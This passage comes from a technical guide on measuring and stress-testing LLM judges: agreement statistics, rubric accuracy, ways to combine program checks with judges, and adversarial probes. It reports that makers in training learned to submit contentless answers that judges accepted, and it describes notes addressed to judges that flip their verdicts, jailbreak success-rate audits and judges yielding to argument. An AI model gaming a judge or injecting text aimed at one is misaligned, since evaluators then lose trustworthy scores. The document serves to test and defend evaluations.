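Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people kept their approval rates but their verdicts were unrelated. In the example, people approve 90% of outputs and the judge approves 100%, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero.

Two groups of human labellers in Peng and colleagues' study agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so the groups agreed far more often than chance would predict.

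Like precision, kappa changes with the mix of good and bad outputs. A judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs are good, but 0.59 if 90% are good. Kappa therefore doesn't replace the two error rates. Measuring the false-accept rate requires many bad outputs. With only 10, an estimated rate of 30% could be off by nearly 30 percentage points either way.

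Measuring how often human labelers agree with one another also helps, because a judge cannot be expected to match people who disagree. If they disagree often, the criterion probably needs rewriting. A developer who adjusts the judge's prompt to fit one set of human labels needs a different set to test the judge.

Anthropic recommends calibrating judges closely against experts, using a separate judge for each aspect of quality, and reading transcripts to see whether the failures are fair. Once the system is robust, people only need to review its verdicts occasionally. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to judges this way. Its product team wrote the criteria, and people still recalibrate the judges periodically.

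### How accurate rubric judges are

Pan and colleagues divided their collection into easier and harder items. They first had four judges mark whole lists of criteria, and discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The same judges then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. Items on which all four now agreed went into the easier set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Items on which those two models agreed became the harder set, and the researchers discarded the others.

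Across 12 judges, balanced accuracy on the harder set ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. Gupta and Joshi report 18 judges, but that count includes judges tested only on the easier items. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.41% on the easier set and 55.97% on the harder one, so its J fell from about 0.69 to 0.12.

The way the labels and the harder set were made affects both ends of that range. o3 helped to set the labels, so its score partly measures agreement with itself, although Gemini 3 Pro, which did not help to set them, scored 83.04%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the harder set. When four judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so this selection lowers their scores.

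The labels were imperfect too. People agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 160 items, so a judge that matched those people perfectly would score about 85%. The best judges may have been close to the highest score possible on the test.

Peng and colleagues got much better results using human labels, newer judges and criteria that people could mark, and they did not seek out items on which judges disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on records of coding agents at work. The human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively, against the final labels. The best judges are therefore about as good as trained people at marking clear criteria, but much less reliable on disputed ones.

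An overall score can also hide a particular weakness. On the coding records, which averaged 49,400 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning but 72.1% on those about tool use. In one example, a judge had to decide whether an assistant had kept its instructions hidden. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but told the user about the hidden rule against revealing it. The judge identified the refusal but missed the disclosure, and marked the criterion as met.

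Errors add up over a list of criteria, as they do over the steps of a long proof. If a judge is 90% accurate on each criterion and its errors are independent, it marks every item on a ten-criterion list correctly only 35% of the time.

### Judge error and specification error

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge marked a criterion incorrectly (a judge error) or because the rubric contains the wrong criteria (a specification error). In the refund example, suppose the agent says that the money will arrive "soon". A judge that accepts this as a date makes a judge error, which raises the score from 0.8 to 1.0. If the agent instead gives a proper date but adds ten paragraphs of apology, there is a specification error, because the reply deserves 1.0 under the rubric even though it is terrible for the customer.

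Specification errors can also penalise good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the user a better result.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. For judge error, they compared five judges with a panel of three leading models on the same rubrics and responses. On medical criteria, GPT-5 disagreed with the panel's majority on 7.4% of verdicts, GPT-4o-mini on 17.1%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 38.1%. Qwen's disagreements were almost always cases where it accepted a criterion that the panel rejected. These percentages are shares of all verdicts, and each judge's wrong acceptances must be a larger share of the verdicts on unmet criteria alone.

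They then trained models using two of the judges and classified 53,447 cases in which the judge had given credit and all three panel members had refused it. There were three main mistakes, each about a third of the total:

- The criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- The response never stated the required point, but the judge inferred it.
- The response was on the right topic but made a different point.

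A language model classified the mistakes, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones, as in the refund rubric, should prevent many of the mistakes in the first group whichever judge a developer uses.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for specification error by training a model with the stronger judge and comparing its responses with those of the original model. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges asked about overall quality without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

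Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because most of the criteria rewarded responses for including something. A longer response is more likely to include what the rubric lists, so even a perfectly accurate judge will tend to favour longer responses. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also language models with their own biases. A comparison by people would be more convincing.

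The criteria were at fault, so a better judge would not have helped. Giving the people or models who write a rubric better information can improve it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

A developer can test for the two errors separately. One group of people first marks the same criteria as the judge, which exposes judge errors. A second group then compares whole outputs without seeing the rubric. If the judge's marks are right but its total scores still favour the outputs the second group likes less, the rubric needs changing.

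### The Coin Flip audit

A judge that agrees with people on one set of outputs may do much worse on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* investigates this problem in safety tests where researchers send a model harmful requests, often altered to get past its training, and a judge decides whether each response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that lead to a harmful response.

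The audit describes three ways in which these responses can differ from those used to validate the judge:

- Attack shift: altered requests can produce strange, distorted text.
- Model shift: each model has its own way of writing.
- Data shift: some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, on four open models using five methods, ranging from asking directly to drawing thousands of responses. The StrongREJECT judge screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers the other 4,272, for a total of 6,642. They rated each response on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the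 hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) as harmful, although they counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. Average accuracy was 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied across combinations; on direct requests, for example, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't make the judges reliable, because their ROC curves stayed close to the diagonal that random guessing produces.

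The near-chance result comes from a difficult selection of responses. StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which any judge should get right, and the remaining harmless responses were all ones that a judge had wrongly rated harmful. The audit can't fully separate this filter's effect from that of the three shifts. Direct requests were also among the hardest to judge for Llama-3.1-8B, so distorted text from attacks can't be the whole explanation. The four judges were specialised models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model from 2026 would do.

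But the flagged responses determine a published attack success rate. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response to a request, which favours methods that try many times. One such method, Best-of-N, draws up to 10,000 responses per request. With that many responses, even a judge that rarely flags harmless ones will probably flag one by mistake.

The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. If a judge reports success on 80% of requests but people confirm only a quarter of the responses it flags, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough. It lowers the rate too much when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request, because at least one of them is then more likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore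 recommend collecting several flagged responses per request, though this helps less if the judge makes the same mistake on all of them.

ReliableBench, one of two datasets proposed in the audit, keeps the 41 requests whose responses judges classified most accurately. This should make scores more trustworthy, but it raises the judges' average accuracy only to 70%, and dropping the requests that are hard to judge may exclude some of the harms that matter most.

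JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. To find out whether these responses were hard for judges in general, the researchers selected responses that three judges all misclassified and tested the fourth on them. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If its errors had been unrelated to the others', its accuracy would have stayed at about 54%.

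## Dividing the work between programs and judges

A program that compares answers may reject "45°" because the reference answer is π/4. A judge would probably recognise the same angle, but it might also approve a wrong answer that the program would have caught. A developer with both kinds of checker can combine them in two ways:

- In an appeal, the judge reads only the outputs that the program rejected, and either of them can pass an output.
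- In a double gate, an output has to pass both.

The judge doesn't have to read everything in either arrangement. In a double gate, the program can run first, and the judge can skip whatever the program rejects.

### What an appeal does to the error rates

Let a₁ and b₁ be the shares of right and wrong outputs that the program accepts. Let a₂ and b₂ be the shares that the judge accepts among the outputs it receives. An output gets through an appeal if the program accepts it, or if the program rejects it and the judge then accepts it. The combined shares are therefore

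right outputs accepted = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂

wrong outputs accepted = b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂

Suppose a rule-based program accepts 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. A judge then reviews the answers the program rejects, and accepts 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Recall rises to 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.60, or 94.4%, but the false-accept rate rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9%. The table compares this judge with a stricter one. The last column assumes that half of all answers are right.

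| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 86.0% | 1.0% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Appeal, judge accepts 10% of wrong answers | 94.4% | 10.9% | 0.835 | 10.4% |
| Appeal, judge accepts 2% of wrong answers | 94.4% | 3.0% | 0.914 | 3.1% |

With the first judge, the appeal makes J slightly worse, even though the judge is much better than a coin toss. The judge receives only 14% of the right answers but 99% of the wrong ones, so its false-accept rate affects J far more than its recall does. The appeal raises J only if b₂ is below a₂(1 − a₁)/(1 − b₁), which is 8.5% here. If the program accepted 93% of right answers, the limit would fall to 4.2%, so a better program needs a stricter judge.

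These formulas are exact when the developer has measured a₂ and b₂ on outputs that the program rejected. Often the developer knows only the judge's rates over all outputs. Using those rates in the formulas assumes that the judge's verdicts are independent of the program's, both among right outputs and among wrong ones.

That assumption can be badly wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on answers to problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set. The judge accepted 93.8% of all right answers, but only 59% of the right answers that a rule-based program had rejected. Right answers in unusual notation are presumably harder for both the program and the judge to recognise.

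### What a double gate does

In a double gate, an output has to get past both checkers, so if their verdicts are independent in the same sense, the shares multiply:

right outputs accepted = a₁a₂

wrong outputs accepted = b₁b₂

Suppose a test suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and a judge accepts 90% and 10%. If both must approve, they accept 85.5% of correct programs and 2% of wrong ones. J is then 0.835, compared with 0.75 for the tests alone and 0.80 for the judge alone. An approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by a/b, which rises from 4.75 for the tests alone to almost 43 for the two checkers together. However, the two checkers also reject about one correct program in seven.

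The 2% estimate is probably too low. Tests catch the obvious failures, so the wrong programs that reach the judge are mostly subtle ones. If the judge accepts 40% of these, the double gate accepts 8% of all wrong programs. The rate still cannot exceed 10%, because the judge alone accepts 10% of wrong programs and the double gate accepts only programs that the judge accepts.

A double gate therefore accepts at most as many wrong outputs as the stricter of its two checkers would alone, while an appeal accepts at least as many as the more lenient one would. This difference matters most in training, where the maker can learn what gets past a checker. In an appeal, the judge reviews every wrong output that the program rejects, so the maker only has to fool the judge.

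### Which combination to use

An appeal suits a program that rejects many correct outputs but accepts hardly any wrong ones, as answer comparison usually does. A double gate suits a program that accepts too many wrong outputs, such as a thin test suite or a word count.

Tests taken from real software projects can have both faults. An appeal would let more wrong patches through, and a double gate would block more right ones. It is better to repair the tests first, or to have a person settle cases where the tests and the judge disagree.

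Some rejections should be final. If the limit is 80 words and a text has 95, a judge has nothing to reconsider.

### Appeals in training

Huang and colleagues tested appeals on a fixed set of answers and then in training. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label 8,000 answers against the reference answers. Two people labelled 1,000 examples, some of them from a fifth collection on general science, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (kappa 0.93).

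Huang and colleagues then ran three popular rule-based programs on the answers from one of the stronger makers. About 99% or more of the answers that each program accepted were right. The paper's average recall of 86% is for the weakest program, which mostly compares strings. The other two averaged about 92% and 93%. In one false reject, the reference answer was the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model had written that number as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Recall was lower for stronger makers, and on the general-science questions it was only 35% to 58%.

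The training experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the maker and problems from DeepScaleR. One run used the best of the three programs alone, and another added an appeal to a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. On the labelled answers, the appeal had raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. The maker trained with the appeal averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone and 41.0% before training. Adding the appeal increased training time by 25.7%.

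Appealing to a different judge helped more on general science, where the same program marked only 47% of right answers as correct. The trained model scored 45.0% with the appeal and 41.4% without it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the first judge on about 20,000 examples of correct judging. On average across the four mathematics collections, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the right answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%. Its precision on the rejected answers rose from 68% to 73%.

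In training, however, the better judge gave worse results. To audit the judge, the researchers used GPT-4o as an oracle, a more trusted checker, which marked the maker's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Around step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply and diverged from the oracle's, which later fell steeply. The maker had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, and the judge accepted them. Even at its best checkpoint, this maker averaged only 55.6% on the benchmarks. On a second mathematics training set, the best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the program alone.

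The labelled test had not revealed this weakness because it contained ordinary attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore built 13 kinds of adversarial probe, which are inputs with a known right verdict designed to make a judge give the wrong one. They tried each kind on 471 problems. Some probes were empty or meaningless, and others included instructions to the judge. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of one kind of probe. Fine-tuning had made the researchers' own judge more vulnerable to five of the six kinds reported in their main results.

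The paper's figures are more mixed than its conclusion that judges that write out text before their verdict are easy to fool. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, accepted at most 1.3% of the probes of any of the six main kinds. The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted more than 20% of the probes of four kinds, but its reward stayed close to the oracle's in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the maker was too weak to find the judge's flaws.

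The xVerify judges, which are classifiers and write out no reasoning, were the most robust. They accepted at most 1.1% of the probes in each main category. When the larger xVerify model judged the appeals in a training run, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's, and the maker was still improving when the run ended.

Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives an answer more chance to influence the judge. This is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. A developer who chooses a classifier for this reason may lose some accuracy, since Pan and colleagues found that written reasoning made judges better at marking rubrics.

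The makers and judges in these training runs were all small models from 2024 and 2025. A leading judge from 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, but a leading maker would also be better at finding the mistakes that remain.

### A cheaper judge for appeals

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the computation needed for appeals against a program's rejections by training a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to output only true or false. The judge runs only when the program rejects an answer, and it adds about 6% to the computation used in training. A version that analysed each answer before giving a verdict was too slow to be practical.

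The same researchers conducted the audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. That figure can't be used directly in the formula for an appeal, which needs the share of right answers that the program rejects.

With TinyV handling appeals, the average scores of two 7-billion-parameter makers rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Almost all of the first maker's gain came from one benchmark, where its score rose by 10.0 points. Xu and colleagues built this benchmark from 250 questions whose answers are hard for programs to mark. The same maker's scores on the other three benchmarks changed by +1.0, −1.2 and +0.8 points. The training problems were also ones on which the program had rejected right answers. Appeals should help most under these conditions, so gains on ordinary problems are likely to be smaller.

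Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. A developer needs that rate to work out whether an appeal raises J.

### Estimating false rejects from a sample

A developer can also use a judge to measure how often the program rejects right answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this during training by sending a random 10% of the program's rejections to TinyV. Suppose that the program accepts 430 of 1,000 answers and rejects 570. The estimate works as follows:

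1. Send a random 57 of the rejected answers to the judge.
2. Count how many it accepts, say 7.
3. Divide by the sampling rate of 0.10, which gives an estimated 70 false rejects among the 570.
4. Add the 430 answers that the program accepted, for an estimated 500 right answers in all.
5. Divide 70 by 500 to get a false-reject rate of 14%.

Cai and colleagues repeat this at every training step and average each new estimate with the earlier ones, because the rate changes as the maker learns.

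The calculation assumes that nearly every answer the program accepted is right, which is reasonable for most answer-comparison programs. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, which is riskier. Suppose the 570 rejected answers include 70 right ones, and the judge accepts 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If it read all 570, it would accept 92, and the estimated false-reject rate would be 17.6% when the true rate is 14%. If it accepted 2% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, the estimate would be 10.8%.

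A developer who knows the judge's error rates on rejected answers can correct for them:

share of rejected answers that are right = (share the judge accepts − b₂) / (a₂ − b₂)

For the first judge this is (0.161 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or about 12.3%, which matches the 70 correct answers out of 570. Someone has to label a sample of rejected answers to find a₂ and b₂, but not at every training step.

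Cai and colleagues trained four small models with several kinds of reward. When the sampled verdicts simply overrode the program's, three of the four models scored lower on average than with the program alone. When the researchers also used the estimated false-reject rate to adjust the training updates, all four scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the program alone.

The poor result for plain appeals seems to conflict with the gains that Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found. But those two teams sent every rejection to the judge, while Cai and colleagues sent only a tenth. With so few rejections reviewed, the maker could earn a reward for one answer and nothing for an equivalent one, which may have made the reward harder to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation.

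When a judge replaced the program entirely, all four models scored lower than they did with the program alone, and one finished below its starting score.

### Splitting a mixed task

In an appeal or a double gate, the program and the judge check the same thing. Many outputs instead have parts that need different checkers. Suppose an agent receives a shop's order records and writes a report for the managers, which includes this sentence: "Revenue rose 12% to $4.2 million in the second quarter, mainly because of repeat customers." A judge that has to mark the whole sentence would need to add up thousands of orders and assess an explanation at the same time. A developer can split the work as follows:

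1. Break the report into claims that can be right or wrong separately. The sentence contains three: the revenue figure, the increase and the cause. A model can draft the list, and a program can flag any number in the report that no claim on the list covers.
2. For each claim, write down what would settle it. Code should check a claim that a calculation on the original data can settle. A judge should check one that depends on reading the supplied text. A person should decide whatever requires knowledge that isn't in the files, or a decision that somebody has to answer for.
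3. Agree on definitions before writing any checks. If nobody has decided whether revenue includes orders that the shop later refunded, a program can calculate the wrong figure perfectly.
4. Give each checker its own evidence. The program should work from the order records, because a table prepared by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.
5. Decide what happens when a claim fails, and which verdict wins if two checkers disagree.

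For this report, the split might be:

| Part of the report | Checker | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $4.2 million, up 12% | Program | Recalculates both figures and allows for rounding |
| The chart agrees with the text | Program | Compares the chart's data with the recalculated figures |
| The summary includes every main finding | Judge | Compares the summary with the rest of the report |
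| Repeat customers were the main cause | All three | Each checks a different part of the claim |
| The shop should start a loyalty scheme | Person | Decides whether the recommendation is sensible |

The claim about the cause needs all three checkers. If revenue rose from $3.75 million to $4.2 million, a program can calculate that repeat customers accounted for, say, $300,000 of the $450,000 increase. A judge can assess whether the report considers other explanations and whether its figures support its claims. But if the shop raised its prices in April and the files don't mention it, only a person who knows the business is likely to notice that the explanation is incomplete.

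Even checking the revenue figure may require a judge, because a program that searches the report for "$4.2 million" would miss "just over four million dollars". Appealing the program's rejections to a judge would fix this, but it would also let the judge approve a wrong total. It is safer to have the judge copy out the figure that the sentence states, without seeing the correct one, and let the program compare the two. The judge might still misread the sentence, but it can't decide that a wrong figure is close enough.

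It makes sense to require the agent's own analysis code to pass both tests and a judge's review. The tests can run the code on a few orders whose total is known, and the judge can read it for faults the tests would miss, such as leaving out one of the shop's branches.

The developer also has to combine the verdicts on separate claims. Averaging them would let clear writing make up for a wrong total. If every claim must pass, each extra claim gives the judge another chance to block a good report. A reasonable compromise is to let a failed calculation block the report, and to send the judge's rejections back for revision or to a person. The same person can review the claims on which the judge answers "Unknown".

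This split leaves people with much less to do. Peng and colleagues needed 12 minutes per item. At that rate, a person would need eight hours to check a report with 40 claims, but only 36 minutes if just three of the claims required human checking.

Before relying on the split, the developer should plant errors in good reports, such as a wrong total, last quarter's chart or a cause that the data contradict, and count how many get through. An error that gets through may have gone to the wrong checker or to none. A person should also read some of the accepted reports in full, because checking a list of claims can't reveal an important finding that the agent left out.

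## Testing a judge adversarially

A simple adversarial test is to plant a wrong total in an otherwise good report. The tester already knows the right verdict, so nobody has to label the report, and a judge that approves it has made a mistake.

An ordinary accuracy test uses labelled outputs that a maker happened to produce, and its result estimates how often the judge will be wrong on similar outputs. Adversarial probes are designed to cause mistakes, so the failure rate on them does not estimate everyday error. The JudgeStressTest collection from the Coin Flip audit lies in between, because its cases are hard but are real responses that people labelled.

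A judge that agrees closely with people on ordinary answers can still accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared judges with people on 500 ordinary answers and found high agreement for both Qwen2.5-72B (a kappa of 0.88) and GPT-4o (0.90). But when the answers had no content, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

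### Six classes of probe

Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the company's policy is that refunds arrive within 5 days. The judge has the policy and must decide whether the agent's reply is correct.

| Class of probe | Example | Right verdict | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without content | A greeting and nothing else | Reject | The judge doesn't check that there is an answer |
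| Right output with one planted error | A good reply that promises 15 days | Reject | The judge recognises the general shape of a good answer and misses the detail |
| Wrong output in better style | The 15-day reply with neat headings and a warm apology | Reject | The judge mistakes polish for correctness |
| Right output reworded | The 5-day reply in different words or a different layout | Accept | The verdict depends on the wording |
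| Unsupported claim of correctness | The 15-day reply with a reference to a policy that doesn't exist | Reject | The judge treats a claim as evidence |
| Text addressed to the judge | The 15-day reply with a note about how to mark it | Reject | The judge obeys text that it should only be assessing |

Five of the six classes test for false accepts, so a judge that rejected everything would pass all five. The sixth, reworded correct outputs, is meant to catch such a judge, and the test should include the original correct outputs too.

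Each probe needs a second version for comparison. If a judge accepts the 15-day reply with the neat headings, the style may not be the reason, because the judge might have accepted the plain version too. Only a difference between its verdicts on the two versions can be attributed to style.

The "known" verdict may also be wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrote answers to change their tone but not their content. GPT-5.6, with its reasoning turned off, kept only 9% of its verdicts when the new tone was angry. The paper attributes this to bias, and an audit of the rewritten answers supports its claim that the content stayed the same. But if the judge's task is to pick the better answer for a customer, it is sensible to mark down an angry one. The rewrite is a fair test only if the judge's sole task is to decide whether the answer is correct.

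Using a model to write probes saves labor, but people need to check them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research institute RAND that generates probes for a given judge and lets a person accept, edit or reject each one. The reviewers found nothing to correct in the probes for essays and single responses. When the software had to plant violations in long records of agents at work, a person had to edit 14 of the 16 records, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with writing the violations.

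The RAND tests also varied the layout of the text on three benchmarks. On two of them, judges did worst when the only changes were blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. They did better with paraphrases, even though those change far more of the text.

### The training run behind One Token

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with empty answers by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had a reference answer for every question and only had to decide whether the maker's answer matched it. During the run, the maker's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

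The researchers gave the trained maker 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of its responses, it wrote the same short phrase announcing some reasoning and then stopped. The judge marked about 90% of the maker's responses as correct.

To find out whether other judges had the same fault, the researchers prepared ten responses without content, so that any acceptance would be a false accept. One response was blank, three were single punctuation marks, and six were stock openings in four languages. The researchers submitted each response as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five collections covering mathematics and general knowledge.

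| Judge | Average false accepts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for judging | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one collection. It matters because a maker in training needs only one response that works. General-Verifier looks safer than GPT-4o on average, but in its worst case it accepted one of the stock openings as the answer to 87.0% of the problems from a mathematics competition.

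Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false accepts with good agreement on ordinary answers, but false accepts rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself, compare its own solution with the reference answer, and approve if the two match, largely ignoring the maker's response. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false accept rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, though on a set of open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

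Asking the judge to reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts had no consistent effect on false accepts. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general-knowledge collection, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K. Written reasoning made judges better at marking rubrics in tests by Pan and colleagues, but developers who adopt it for that reason should repeat the probes afterwards.

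To retrain the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 judging examples published by other researchers and added 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Its false accept rate fell to 0.1% on average, and its kappa with people on ordinary answers was 0.90, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more.

Most of that improvement probably came from the ordinary examples. Another judge, built from the same model and trained on the 160,000 examples alone, averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The added examples also resemble the probes: none of the ten test responses appeared among them, but an opening sentence with no solution after it is the same kind of input as a stock opening phrase. The 0.1% is therefore good evidence that the judge rejects answers without content, but very little evidence that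 it catches planted errors or false citations. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has used this judge as the reward in a training run, which is where the original judge failed.

### Judges from 2026

The judges in that study are now old models, and newer ones may well reject a blank answer reliably. But 2026 judges have had trouble with subtler probes in tests.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* compares judges that write text with classifiers such as Jev, which it calls decision models. Adding fake citations to an answer changed about 30% of each text-writing judge's verdicts, including those of Claude Opus with reasoning turned on. An invented citation shouldn't change any verdict, but this figure counts changes in either direction, so it isn't a false-accept rate. The decision models were at least as robust to fake citations.

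A note addressed to the evaluator reversed no more than 4.7% of verdicts for five of the decision models, about the same as for judges that write text. For two others, Jev 1.14 and Mercury-Decide, it reversed 23.3% and 49.0%. Classifiers were the most robust judges in earlier tests by Huang and colleagues, but these newer results suggest that output format alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

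*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, examines what happens when someone disputes a judge's verdict. Nine judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assessed items such as possibly toxic messages and essays that a model may have written. The researchers first found that 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge, changed for no good reason, for example when they repeated the request or added a random string to the prompt. They then challenged the verdicts without offering any new evidence. A single claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed about 27% of them. After ten rounds of argument from another language model, the judges had changed 62% to 91% of their verdicts, depending on the task.

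Judges' consistency on repeated requests did not predict how well they held to their verdicts when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when nothing of substance changed, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

A developer should expect lower percentages than these on typical work, because the researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. They also report that far more verdicts changed for the worse than for the better. Some of that imbalance would occur by chance, since a judge that is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and reverses verdicts at random will, on average, spoil four right verdicts for every wrong one it corrects.

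A judge that scores a benchmark gives one verdict and never sees a reply, so the result matters most for revision loops such as Microsoft's, in which the maker can keep defending its work for as many rounds as the developer allows. Judging each new version in a fresh session avoids the problem.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a fault that an ordinary test missed. Models had to decide whether people qualified for something under written rules with several layers of exceptions. In the main tests in March 2026, no model approved an applicant who didn't qualify. The researchers later added harder scenarios, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all wrongly approved an applicant who fell into a gap between the exceptions. This was only one scenario, but after the March results a developer might have assumed that these models never made this kind of error.

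### Running the test

A developer can test a judge in six steps:

1. Fix the judge. Record the exact version of the model, the prompt, the settings and the date. Companies change the models behind their services, and several results in *Confidently Wrong* did not repeat six weeks later with the same prompt and test software.
2. Build matched pairs. Start with outputs that people have confirmed as right or wrong, and change one thing at a time. If a probe adds both an error and a warmer tone, nobody can tell which of them affected the verdict.
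3. Have a person check the pairs, including those on which the judge did as expected. A supposed error may turn out to be harmless.
4. Repeat every request. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, uses three to five repeats and turns off caching, since a stored response would make any judge look perfectly consistent. When the judge compares two outputs, it sees them in both orders.
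5. Report false accepts for each class of probe, with the worst class beside the average, and report false rejects separately.
6. Keep some classes unseen. The developer uses the others to improve the judge's prompt or training, and runs the reserved ones only at the end.

Rerunning the judge on identical inputs provides a baseline. If the judge changes 6% of its verdicts on identical inputs and 10% when the inputs are reworded, rewording accounts for only about 4 percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports some of its results as changes beyond this baseline. Using six reruns instead of three moved another of its measures by only 1 to 4 percentage points, so a few repeats are usually enough.

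The class on which a judge does worst needs a second test with fresh probes, because small samples can make a class look weak by chance. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of probes in each of 20 classes, and the developer tries 10 probes from each. There is an 83% chance that at least one class will show an error rate of 20% or more.

Reserved classes help developers avoid mistaking a narrow fix for a general improvement. If a judge accepts blank answers, a developer can add a line about them to the prompt, and the judge will do well on the next test, but it may not get better at anything else. Once the developer uses the results from a reserved class to change the judge, that class is no longer unseen, so developers need to keep adding new ones.

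### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the judge rejects all 300 of the wrong outputs in a set of probes. Its false-accept rate could still be about 1%.

If the true rate is f and the probes are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n probes is

(1 − f)ⁿ

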